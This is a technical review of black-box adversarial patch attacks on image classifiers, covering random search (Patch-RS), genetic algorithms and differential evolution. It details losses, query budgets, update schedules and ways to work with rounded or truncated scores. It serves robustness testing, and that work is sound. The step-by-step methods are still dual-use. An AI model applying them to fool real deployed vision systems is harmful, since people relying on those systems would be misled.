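# Evolutionary and random-search optimization of adversarial patches from model confidence scores

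## Patches, confidence scores and the cost of a query

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that someone overwrites with arbitrary pixel values to change a classifier's prediction. The classifiers are neural networks that take a photograph and return a probability for each label they know. Those trained on ImageNet, the standard research collection of labelled photographs, mostly choose among 1,000 labels. Anyone who can submit images and read the probabilities can search for a patch by repeatedly changing it, resubmitting the image, and keeping each change that lowers the probability of the right label. Random search does this with a single patch. Evolutionary algorithms work with one or more candidates, alter or combine them, and keep the better ones.

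Both kinds of search use only the network's confidence scores, which researchers call score-based access. They don't need its weights or its gradients (the derivatives that give the effect of each pixel on the output). Each trial uses one query, which means passing one image through the classifier and reading its scores. The number of queries needed to change a label is hard to interpret unless the patch size, the goal of the attack and the loss are specified.

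### A visible square instead of faint noise

Most early work on fooling classifiers dealt with faint changes, where the attacker may alter every pixel but only slightly. In the ImageNet results collected in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks without access to the model's internals, the usual limit is 0.05 per pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The altered image looks the same to a person. A patch attack must leave nearly all the pixels unchanged but can give the few inside the patch any colour, so the patch is plainly visible. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) argues that this matters less than it might seem, since many models run with nobody checking each input, and a person who does notice the patch may take it for art.

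Brown and colleagues made their patches with gradients. They pasted the patch into a training photograph at a random place, scale and rotation, computed how each patch pixel affected the log-probability of a chosen label, adjusted the pixels to increase it, and repeated this over many photographs. Because they maximized the average over images, places and transformations, a single patch also worked in new scenes. In their best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well, so the sticker's effect did not come only from resembling a toaster.

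A year earlier, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) had worked on a narrower problem without using gradients, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*. They looked for parts of a face to black out so that VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, would name the wrong person. They covered the face with three rectangles filled with zeros, each defined by four numbers that fix its corners, so the search ran over twelve numbers. At every step they shifted these numbers by a random amount, read the network's probability for the right person, and computed a figure of merit, which was the probability of an error multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the rectangles cover more of the face. They always accepted a better candidate, and they accepted a worse one with a probability equal to its figure of merit divided by the current one. This rule, the Metropolis method from statistical physics,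 lets the search escape local optima. After 1,000 steps they had fairly small rectangles that changed the predicted identity, often by covering the nose.

By 2016, attackers could therefore search for a patch's position and shape using only confidence scores, but that search did not include the colours inside the rectangles. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), a random-search framework for attacks that change few pixels, describes the earlier method as producing patches with unoptimized content. Optimizing the content raises the number of unknowns from a dozen to more than a thousand.

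### The problem and its size

Take an image x with correct label y, and a square patch with sides of s pixels. The tester chooses the patch's top-left corner (a, b) and its content P, a block of s × s × 3 colour values. Write x(a, b, P) for the image with the block pasted in, and f for the classifier's scores. The task is then:

minimize L( f( x(a, b, P) ) ) over a, b and P,

where every value in P lies in [0, 1], the patch lies wholly inside the image, and the search evaluates f at most N times. L is the loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and N is the query budget. The side s stays fixed throughout. Fawzi and Frossard rewarded small occlusions; here a smaller patch earns nothing, and the search may as well use every pixel it has.

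ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. Three patch sizes recur in the literature on score-based search:

| Patch | Pixels | Share of the image | Colour values to choose | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.8% | 1,200 | 42,025 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 3.2% | 4,800 | 34,225 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% | 7,500 | 30,625 |

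The two coordinates of the patch's corner bring the number of unknowns to 1,202, 4,802 and 7,502. Croce and colleagues use 20 × 20 patches for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, and 40 × 40 for targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen label. They use 50 × 50 for universal patches, which are meant to work on unseen images. A universal patch must also work at any position, so the attack doesn't optimize its coordinates and has 7,500 unknowns.

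The gradient can be estimated from the scores, but this takes many queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did it for faint changes by nudging one value up and down and comparing the two losses, which takes two queries per value. They calculated that one complete gradient for a network with 299 × 299 inputs would take 536,406 queries, so they updated only a few values at a time. On a 20 × 20 patch, the same method needs 2,400 queries per gradient, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows four steps. Other estimators use fewer queries by nudging all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results, but they are less accurate. Random search needs no gradient estimate. As Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the search proposes a change, uses one query to test it, and keeps it only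 if the loss has fallen. This works equally well for the patch's position, which moves in whole pixels and has no gradient in the ordinary sense.

### Two losses, and how to get them from probabilities

For untargeted attacks Croce and colleagues minimize the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others:

L = z_y − max z_r, with r running over every label except y.

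The z's are logits, the raw numbers that a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong, so its sign doubles as the test for success. For a targeted attack with target label t they use the cross-entropy:

L = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all labels k.

Both formulas contain logits, and a tester with score-based access often sees only probabilities. That turns out to be enough. The network obtains its probabilities from the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), and so log p_k = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j). The second term is the same for every label. Subtract one log-probability from another and it cancels:

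log p_y − log p_r = z_y − z_r.

The strongest rival is the same label whether ranked by logits or by probabilities, because the softmax preserves order. The formula above for the cross-entropy is equal to −log p_t. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities do not determine the logits, but neither loss depends on that constant. Unlike the other loss, the cross-entropy never goes below zero, so in a targeted attack the tester has to check the predicted label to know when to stop.

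Not everyone includes the logarithm. Javeri and colleagues subtract the raw probabilities of the two leading labels. This difference reaches zero at the same moment as the logit margin, but the two can disagree about whether a single step is an improvement. Suppose the true class has probability 0.90 and its rival 0.05, and a proposed change brings these to 0.80 and 0.04, with the rest spread over other labels. The raw difference falls from 0.85 to 0.76, so a random search would keep the change. The log difference rises from 2.89 to 3.00, so the search would reject it. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential for their gradient-based attack, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one label and the raw numbers then hardly move. Random search uses only the direction of a change, so it probably suffers less from this, but experiments that differ in whether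 they take the logarithm are still running different searches.

All of the above assumes full-precision scores. If an interface rounds to three decimals and the true class has a score of 0.9997, the tester sees 1.000 for the true class and 0.000 for everything else. Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity, so the margin is infinite for every proposal until another class rises above 0.0005. Until then, a rule that accepts only improvements cannot tell which proposals are better. Rounding is a bigger problem for targeted attacks. If the true class has a score of 0.999, the other 999 labels share 0.001, an average of about one in a million each, and the chosen target's score may round to zero for a long time.

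Some services truncate their output, returning only the top few labels and their scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) counts access to part of the probability vector as score-based too. Real services often work this way. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks, mentions that Clarifai's models return at most 200 classes. For an untargeted attack, the top two scores are enough. As long as the true label ranks first, the second label is its strongest rival, and once the true label loses first place, the attack has succeeded. With only the top score, the tester can push the true label down but cannot see which rival is rising. A targeted attack has no loss to compute until the target label enters the list.

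Suya and colleagues tested this last case, with faint changes rather than patches. They allowed 100,000 queries and revealed only the top label and its confidence. Their adaptation of Square Attack, a strong random-search method, beat the previous best attack for that setting but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. The label-only attack keeps the target in first place throughout while bringing the image closer to the original. A patch search can't easily do this because it must leave everything outside the patch unchanged.

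Some scores are not softmax outputs. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 preprint that its authors later replaced, reports that Google Cloud Vision returned scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, in a list whose length varied from image to image.

The cancellation above does not hold for such numbers, and the tester can use only the ordering they provide. In that case the attack minimized the highest score among labels that meant something like "gun". Defenders can also deliberately distort the scores without changing the predicted label, as Dashtbani and colleagues do.

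### What to count

The query budget is the largest number of queries the search may make for one image. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000 for untargeted patches and 50,000 for targeted ones. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images for which the attack reaches its goal within that budget. Mahmood and Rathbun also divide by only the correctly classified images. If a classifier gets 380 of 500 photographs right and a search fools it on 304 of those 380, the success rate is 80%. Some papers instead report robust error, the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. In this example, robust error includes the 120 original mistakes and is 84.8%.

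The mean and median number of queries depend on how the tester counts failures. Croce and colleagues compute both over all attacked images, counting each image that survives at the full query budget. One of their comparison methods, a gradient-based patch attack that uses estimated gradients, succeeded on 40.6% of images against a ResNet, another standard ImageNet network, with a mean of 6,870 queries and a median of 10,000. The median equals the budget because more than half the images survived. Failures contribute 5,940 queries to the mean, so the successful attacks took about 2,300 queries each on average. Averaging over successes only would have made a weak attack look fast. The section "How to judge a reported query count" covers other faults in comparing such figures.

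### Why an owner would search without gradients

A model's owner can compute its gradients, but attacks that don't use them are still a useful test because an outsider doesn't have them. The query count estimates how many queries an outsider would need. Some systems also have no usable gradient. Suya and colleagues point out that gradient-free attacks apply to non-differentiable models, where estimating a gradient makes little sense. For other systems, computing the gradient takes too much computation. Croce and colleagues tested two classifiers of handwritten digits that run 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, inside every prediction. When the other attacks in their comparison could change 12 pixels, the classifiers were wrong on at most 31% and 28% of 100 test digits. Random search raised those error rates to 55% and 51%, showing that the classifiers were much less robust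 than they had appeared.

Score-only search can outperform gradient attacks even when gradients are easy to compute. When attacks could change 50 scattered pixels of an ImageNet photograph, a VGG network misclassified 98.2% of images under random search, compared with 87.0% under the better of two gradient attacks. Choosing which pixels to change is a combinatorial problem, and gradients are a poor guide to it.

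With patches, by contrast, gradient attacks do better than random search. Against the ResNet, a gradient attack that also moved the patch fooled the classifier on 82.2% of images with untargeted 20 × 20 patches, compared with 79.5% for Patch-RS, the random-search method for patches. For targeted 40 × 40 patches, the figures were 94.8% and 55.6%. Most of the images on which Patch-RS failed were therefore vulnerable to a targeted patch that it had not found within 50,000 queries, and a model owner who ran only Patch-RS would wrongly conclude that nearly half the images were safe. Running both attacks is useful because the gradient attack can show whether a patch exists, while the score-only search shows how many queries an outsider would need to find one.

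## Genetic algorithms and differential evolution: what each generation costs

Random search keeps a single patch, while genetic algorithms and differential evolution keep a population of candidates, from six to 400 in the attacks that follow, and replace its members in rounds called generations. Every new candidate requires one query, so a run of G generations with N candidates takes about N × G queries. Scoring the starting population brings the total to N × (G + 1), but papers usually quote N × G. With a fixed query budget, doubling the population halves the number of generations.

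### Selection, crossover and mutation

A genetic algorithm repeats three operations. Selection picks parents, favouring candidates with better scores. Crossover builds a child by taking some values from one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation then changes some of the child's values at random, introducing values that neither parent had.

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used all three against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Theirs is a targeted attack that makes faint changes to the whole image. It starts from six copies of the photograph, each with different random noise, and passes all six through the classifier. The algorithm ranks them by fitness, which is

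log p_t − log(1 − p_t),

where p_t is the probability of the target label. Since this number rises whenever p_t rises, it puts the candidates in the same order as p_t itself. The logarithms only change how strongly selection favours the leaders.

The algorithm carries the best of the six candidates into the next generation unchanged, which is called elitism, and fills the other five places with children. For each child, it draws two parents with probabilities given by a softmax over the fitness values, and takes each noise value from one parent or the other. It then adds fresh noise to a random share of the values and clips the result to the allowed range. If the program stores the best candidate's score, each generation requires only five new queries.

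The crossover rule, as printed, can favor the worse parent, which matters to anyone reimplementing the algorithm. Each value comes from the first parent with probability fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂), but fitness is negative whenever p_t is below one half, which is likely to be most of the run in a targeted attack. Suppose the first parent gives the target label a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.0001. Their fitness values are about −4.6 and −9.2, so the child gets only about a third of its values from the first parent, even though that parent is much better. Using the softmax weights here as well would fix this.

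The population of six is a compromise. Alzantot and colleagues compared several sizes in a trial on 20 images. A larger population explores more in each generation and so needs fewer generations, but each generation takes more queries.

In the main experiment, on 100 photographs with randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded every time, with a median of 11,081 queries, or about 1,850 generations. A plainer version of the algorithm also succeeded every time but needed a median of 97,493 queries. The full version evolves the noise on a coarse grid and stretches it to the size of the image, which leaves fewer values to find. It also makes mutations rarer and smaller each time the best candidate goes 100 generations without improving. The comparison switches both refinements on together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

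### Differential evolution, one step by hand

Differential evolution takes its mutations from the population itself. To make a child for candidate i, it draws three other candidates at random and adds a scaled difference between two of them to the third:

v = x_r1 + F × (x_r2 − x_r3)

F is a fixed number, often around 0.5. When the candidates are far apart, their differences are large and the search takes long steps. The steps shrink as the candidates gather around a good solution, so the step size needs no preset schedule. Many versions then apply crossover, which copies some of candidate i's values into the child. Finally, the algorithm compares the child with candidate i alone and keeps the better of the two.

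Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to the smallest patch there is. A candidate consists of five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. They set F to 0.5 and left out crossover. Here is one mutation with invented numbers:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
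| x_r2 | 140 | 60 | 250 | 90 | 20 |
| x_r3 | 100 | 70 | 150 | 110 | 80 |
| 0.5 × (x_r2 − x_r3) | 20 | −5 | 50 | −10 | −30 |
| Child | 140 | 75 | 250 | 30 | 30 |

The child is a bright red pixel at column 140, row 75. The tester pastes it into the photograph and queries the model once. Suppose the true label now has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for candidate i. The child is better, so it replaces candidate i. If the probability had been 0.70, candidate i would have stayed, and the query would still have counted. One generation repeats this step for every member of the population, so a population of 400 uses 400 queries per generation.

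Su and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3, where the standard method has a minus. The plus is almost certainly a slip. With the numbers above, it would put the child at column 240 with a red value of 400. The image is only 227 pixels wide, and its colour values stop at 255.

The one-to-one contest in the last step keeps the population varied. A mediocre candidate in a little-explored part of the image survives as long as its own challengers are worse, even if candidates elsewhere score better. Su and colleagues give this variety as a reason for choosing the method.

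### The one-pixel result on ImageNet

The population had 400 members and the limit was 100 generations, or 40,000 queries by the usual count. The ImageNet target was AlexNet, a network from 2012. The attack changed the label on 16.04% of a random sample of 150 images, and successful attacks took an average of 25,600 queries, or 64 generations.

The figure of 25,600 queries is of historical interest, but it is not a good estimate of how many are needed to produce a first wrong label. The search stopped early only when the true label's probability fell below 5%. The model can misclassify an image well before that point, so some of the queries probably came after the image was misclassified. The fitness function was the true label's probability, with no term for the strongest rival label. Su and colleagues attribute the wrong answers' low confidence, which averaged 22.91%, to this choice. The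 margin loss would also have rewarded raising a rival label's probability.

They also checked whether evolution helped by comparing it with randomly chosen pixels on a distorted version of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Against a VGG16 network, differential evolution succeeded on 63.53% of images and random pixels on 15.57%. The gap was much smaller for another network, at 68.71% against 49.70%. It is unclear how many random tries the baseline used, because the description gives 100 per image but also gives both methods 80,000 evaluations, twice what the population and generation limit allow.

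A bigger difficulty for anyone choosing a search method is that the random baseline draws a fresh pixel every time and never builds on the best one so far, whereas random search as in Patch-RS does. Beating this baseline shows that learning from earlier queries helps, but a search that keeps only one candidate can also learn from them.

### Scattered pixels and solid shapes

An attacker who can change several pixels can scatter them or put them side by side. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) used differential evolution to compare the two arrangements in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. They attacked four multimodal models, which classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list ("a photo of" followed by the name of each class). They also attacked two networks trained on ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 and VAN. For each model, they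 used 100 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

The attacks changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels. In the scattered version, every pixel has its own coordinates, so 16 pixels take 80 numbers. The other versions arrange the pixels in a row, a column, one of two diagonals or a square patch, and need only one pair of coordinates for the whole shape, so 16 pixels take 50. With 300 candidates and 100 generations, each attack could use 30,000 queries.

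Their algorithm is greedier than the one-pixel attack. It creates every child from the best candidate in the population, whereas Su and colleagues used a random one. The algorithm then pools the old and new candidates and keeps the best 300 of the 600. The population converges faster this way, but it can lose variety early.

In the targeted attacks with 16 pixels, the best arrangement depended on the model:

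| Model | Kind | Best arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Multimodal | Square patch | 74% |
| CLIP | Multimodal | Scattered | 68% |
| GroupViT | Multimodal | Scattered | Over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Multimodal | Square patch | Almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-trained | Scattered | About 45% |
| VAN | ImageNet-trained | Scattered | About 25% |

Untargeted attacks did better, by about 25 percentage points on ALIGN but only about 5 on the two ImageNet networks. A 4 × 4 patch, less than 0.02% of the image, fooled ALIGN on 99% of photographs. Blindly sampled patches of the same size, again the baseline, already reached 85%, so most of that success reflects a fragile model, and evolution added the other 14 points.

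Botocan and colleagues suggest that architecture explains the difference. Three of the multimodal models use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles, and scattered pixels can disturb more tiles at once. ALIGN uses a convolutional network, whose small filters slide over the image, and a solid block can fill a whole filter. Success on ALIGN rose more between 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 patches than between 3 × 3 and 4 × 4, which fits this explanation because the network's filters are 3 × 3. But ResNet-50 is also convolutional, and scattered pixels worked best against it. ALIGN is the only convolutional multimodal model in the sample, so the cause could equally be something else about it, such as its training data.

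The study has two limits for someone testing an ImageNet classifier. It reports success within 30,000 queries but not how many queries the successful attacks used. Its largest patch has 16 pixels, compared with 400 in a 20 × 20 patch, so low success on ResNet-50 at this size is weak evidence about patches of the usual sizes.

### A whole-image attack and an infrared patch

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, made a population-based attack nearly as query-efficient as a single-candidate search. Their QuEry Attack makes faint, untargeted changes to the whole image. On ImageNet, it evaluates 70 candidates per generation for up to 1,200 generations, or at most 84,000 queries. To pick a parent, it draws 25 candidates at random and takes the best. Crossover swaps a stretch of pixels between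 two parents, and mutation adds a coloured square.

QuEry Attack and Square Attack, a single-candidate random search for faint changes, both succeeded on at least 99% of ImageNet images at the tightest limit tested, 6 steps out of 255 per colour value. The median query counts were 77 for QuEry Attack and 86 for Square Attack on VGG-16, 211 and 248 on ResNet-50, and 276 and 263 on Inception-v3.

A population of 70 uses 70 queries before producing its first child. A median of 77 therefore means nearly half the attacks on VGG-16 ended within the starting population, before any selection or crossover, and even 276 queries is less than four generations. The starting candidates carry vertical stripes, and both the stripes and the square mutations come from Square Attack. Lapid and colleagues themselves stress how much the stripes contributed. The near tie is probably due more to these shared ingredients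 than to evolution.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses differential evolution to design a single black patch of curved lines to mislead vision-language models that read infrared images. The patch has few parameters, which switch the cells of a 5 × 5 grid on or off and bend their edges. On 300 images of people, it changed the predicted class in 94.33% of cases for one CLIP model and 34.33% for another.

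Their search is not score-based, because its fitness function uses the internal features of the image encoder. It also needs more than one query per candidate, because it scores each candidate on a batch of images with random distortions. A population of 50 over 100 generations gives 5,000 candidates, so with ten images per candidate, for instance, the run would take 50,000 passes through the model.

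### What a gradient estimate costs

Gradient estimation also takes several queries per step, but uses them to measure a direction. Measuring every colour value separately would exhaust the query budget in a few steps, so practical attacks use a rough estimate. Croce and colleagues built one such attack from Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches (LOAP), a gradient attack that alternates between changing the patch's colours and moving it.

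Their score-only version of LOAP works as follows. It draws a random direction s, with one number for every colour value in the patch, and queries the classifier twice, once with the patch shifted a little along s and once with it shifted the opposite way. With η as the size of the shift, the difference between the two losses gives the slope along s:

(L(x + ηs) − L(x − ηs)) / 2η

The attack multiplies s by this slope and adds the result to a running estimate of the gradient. It uses ten queries for five random directions. It then changes every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, and uses one more query to test whether moving the patch five pixels in a random direction helps. Each step therefore takes 11 queries, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 909 steps.

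The score-only version of LOAP is limited by poor directions more than by a shortage of steps, since LOAP takes 1,000 steps with true gradients. With 1,200 colour values to adjust, five random directions capture on average only about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length. Keeping a running estimate of the gradient helps, but the older parts of the estimate come from earlier versions of the patch.

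The results fit this explanation. With untargeted patches on a VGG network, LOAP succeeded on 98.3% of images with true gradients, but on 55.1% with estimated gradients when limited to 10,000 queries. Patch-RS reached 87.8% with the same number of queries. For targeted 40 × 40 patches, 50,000 queries allow about 4,545 steps, and score-only LOAP succeeded on 23.9% of images, compared with 72.7% for Patch-RS. Score-only LOAP also had a weaker location search, trying one direction per step where the original tried four, so poor gradients may not explain the whole drop in success.

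Population-based attacks have done reasonably well against gradient estimation when making faint changes to a whole image. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues needed a median of 11,081 queries, compared with 13,099 and 14,737 for two gradient estimators from the same period. The older ZOO attack needed 2.6 million and succeeded on only 18% of the images. These medians count only successful attacks, so ZOO's covers only that 18%. The lead over the two newer estimators is modest, and because it was measured on whole images, it doesn't show that a genetic algorithm would beat score-only LOAP on a patch.

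### When a population is worth its queries

A population is most useful when each candidate consists of few numbers and good solutions are scattered. The one-pixel attack meets both conditions, because it has only five numbers to find and a pixel's effect can change abruptly from one position to the next. Hundreds of candidates cover many positions at once, so the search is less likely to settle on a poor one than if it used a single candidate.

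Large patches are harder for differential evolution because each child is a combination of existing candidates. Without crossover, and apart from rounding and clipping, the search stays within the space spanned by its starting population, which has at most 399 dimensions for 400 candidates. This is ample for one pixel, but a 20 × 20 patch with a free position has 1,202 unknowns, so the search could not move in most directions. Crossover avoids this limit by mixing individual values, and genetic algorithms avoid it because their mutations add fresh noise.

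When the patch can move, crossover may combine parents whose colours are adapted to different parts of the photograph, and the mixture may suit neither place. How much this weakens the attack in practice is an open question.

Ten thousand queries allow 25 generations of 400 candidates, 142 generations of 70, or 1,666 generations of six. A single-candidate search can test nearly 10,000 changes to its patch. In the untargeted test, Patch-RS succeeded on half of the images with fewer than 450 queries each, which is enough to score the starting members of a population of 400 and fewer than 50 of their offspring. When queries are scarce and the patch has more than a thousand values, a single-candidate search is the better first choice.

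Genetic algorithms and differential evolution become more attractive when time is scarcer than queries. The members of a generation don't depend on one another, so a tester can submit them all at once, whereas a single-candidate search has to wait for each answer before proposing the next candidate. Lapid and colleagues count this as a major advantage of their attack. Submitting candidates in parallel shortens the run but doesn't change the number of queries.

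Much of this is inference, because none of the evolutionary attacks above was compared with Patch-RS on the same square patches with the same budget. Croce and colleagues included no genetic algorithm or differential evolution in their patch experiments. The closest substitute is the near tie between QuEry Attack and Square Attack, but that comparison used faint changes rather than patches. Among later patch attacks, IMPACT uses differential evolution (see "Patches in several pieces: irregular shapes and strokes"), while CamoPatch keeps one parent and one child, a (1+1) evolution strategy (see "Patches built from circles or watermarks to be less visible").

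## Patch-RS: improving a patch by random search

Patch-RS is the patch version of Sparse-RS. Croce and colleagues also apply the same search loop to scattered pixels and to thin frames around the edge of an image. The loop is simple, so the method's performance depends mostly on which changes it tries.

### The loop

Sparse-RS describes an attack by M, the set of pixels to change, and Δ, the values to write there. For a patch, M is the block of pixels that the patch covers and Δ is its content. The search runs as follows:

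1. Choose a starting M and Δ, write Δ into the photograph at M, and query the classifier. Store the loss as L*.
2. Make a randomly altered copy of the current attack.
3. Write the altered version into a fresh copy of the original photograph and query the classifier.
4. If the new loss is below L*, keep the altered version and store its loss as L*. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Stop if the attack has reached its goal or used up its budget. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

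The general version can alter both M and Δ in step 2. Patch-RS alters only one of them per query, and in untargeted attacks it makes four changes to the content for each change of position (see "Searching for the patch's position"). Step 3 uses the original photograph so that moving the patch restores the pixels it had covered.

Suppose the starting patch leaves a margin of 4.1. The search paints a yellow square on the patch, but this raises the margin to 4.6, so it discards the change. It then paints a blue square somewhere else and keeps it because the margin falls to 3.2. Any later change must bring the margin below 3.2 to be kept.

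Step 4 never accepts a worse candidate, unlike the Metropolis rule that Fawzi and Frossard used. The search can therefore leave a poor solution only if a single change produces a better one, which is a good reason to begin with large changes.

The code that Croce and colleagues published also keeps any candidate that reaches the attack's goal, even if the loss has not fallen. This makes no difference with the margin loss, because a negative margin is lower than any positive one, but it can matter in a targeted attack. The target's probability might slip from 0.30 to 0.29, which raises the cross-entropy, while the leading label's probability drops from 0.35 to 0.25. The target now ranks first, but following step 4 strictly would discard the successful patch.

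### The starting patch and the changes to it

Patch-RS starts from a black square and paints 1,000 smaller squares on it at random positions. Each has one of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. In the published code, the small squares on a 20 × 20 patch are one to four pixels wide. They cover each pixel about 19 times on average, so hardly any of the original background is left. This initialization uses only one query, to score the finished patch.

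To change the content, the search picks a random place inside the patch and fills a square there with one of the same eight colours. The squares start large and shrink to single pixels. For single pixels, the code always picks a colour that differs from the current one, because otherwise one proposal in eight would leave the patch unchanged and waste a query.

Croce and colleagues use only extreme colours because they expect larger changes to fool the classifier sooner. Extreme colours would also be enough if the loss were a linear function of the colour values, because some best patch would then have every value at 0 or 1. Neural networks are not linear, so the best patch may well contain intermediate colours. But the restriction makes the search space much smaller by replacing 1,200 continuous unknowns with 1,200 choices between two values.

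Late in the run, Patch-RS changes only one colour channel of one pixel at a time, switching it between 0 and 1. If only a pixel's red value is wrong, switching a random channel corrects the pixel one time in three, while drawing a new colour from the other seven corrects it one time in seven. Once most of the patch is good, most of the remaining improvements are probably small corrections like this.

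### What it takes from Square Attack

Patch-RS takes its coloured squares, their gradual shrinking and the extreme values from Square Attack, the random search for faint changes that QuEry Attack roughly matched. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the whole photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving every colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full amount allowed. The search then picks squares at random places, sets each channel inside the square to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the square if the margin falls. With a limit of 0.05 per value, this fooled a ResNet-50 on every correctly classified image in a set of 1,000, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11.

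The output of a small filter in the first layer of a convolutional network can change most when every pixel under the filter changes. A good update should therefore contain as many complete filter positions as possible, which favors squares. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 × 18 rectangle none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, is best for any number of pixels that can hold at least one filter.

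This only concerns the largest possible change in the first layer, which need not lower the loss. The measurements are more convincing. On the ResNet-50, the attack needed a mean of 339 queries when each update changed scattered pixels, 93 when it changed a rectangle and 73 when it changed a square. Uniform squares also worked better, as the mean rose from 73 to 153 when every value inside the square moved up or down independently.

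All of these tests used convolutional networks. Vision transformers process images as tiles, so there is less reason to expect squares to be the best shape for them.

Patch-RS replaces the stripes in the content search with the mosaic and adds the single-channel changes at the end. It also removes the limit on each value, because a patch may take any colour.

### The update schedule for a 20 × 20 patch

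The side of each new square is √α × s, where s is the side of the patch and α is roughly the share of the patch that the square covers. For untargeted attacks α starts at 0.4. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Patch-RS halves it at iterations 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a 20 × 20 patch the formula gives a side of about 12.6 pixels at the start, then 8.9, 6.3 and so on. A program has to turn these into whole pixels, and it matters how:

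| Iterations | α | √α × 20 | Rounded to nearest | Rounded down, as in the Sparse-RS code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 13 | 12 |
| 11–50 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 51–200 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 6 | 6 |
| 201–500 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.025 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.0125 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.00625 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,001–10,000 | 0.003 to 0.0008 | 1.1 to 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

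The Sparse-RS code rounds down, whereas Square Attack rounds to the nearest pixel. Rounding down makes single-pixel changes begin after 2,000 iterations instead of 4,000. Single-channel changes take up the second half of the single-pixel phase, so they start at about iteration 6,000 instead of 7,000.

Either way, most of the budget goes to very small changes. With rounding down and four content changes in every five queries, iterations 2,001 to 6,000 give about 3,200 single-pixel proposals, or eight per pixel. Each pixel has seven other colours to try, but the draws are random, so nearly a third of the 2,800 possible changes are never tried. The last 4,000 iterations give about 3,200 single-channel proposals for 1,200 values, and around 7% of the values are never selected. Even after the full budget, a patch can therefore still have untested single-value changes that would improve it.

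For targeted attacks with 40 × 40 patches, α starts at 0.1. Since 10% of 1,600 pixels equals 40% of 400, the squares go through the same sizes. The budget of 50,000 queries makes each stage five times as long.

The halving points are also worth checking when implementing the search from a published description. The list in the Square Attack paper omits iteration 500, but both the Sparse-RS code and torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, include it. Without the halving at 500, every later square has twice the area before rounding. With rounding down, the single-pixel phase then starts after 4,000 iterations instead of 2,000.

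The schedule scales with the query budget. After 1,000 queries, a run with a budget of 10,000 is still painting 3 × 3 squares, while a run with a budget of 1,000 has been changing single pixels since about query 200. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with 1,000 queries should therefore run the search with that budget, rather than use the success rate at query 1,000 of a longer run, which follows a different schedule.

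Croce and colleagues found evidence that a shrinking schedule helps when they attacked a VGG network by changing scattered pixels. When they kept the size of the changes constant instead, small changes still fooled the classifier on most images but needed a higher median number of queries, and the largest changes clearly lowered the success rate. The same probably holds for patches, where large squares would explore quickly at first and single pixels would refine the result, but the experiment didn't include patches.

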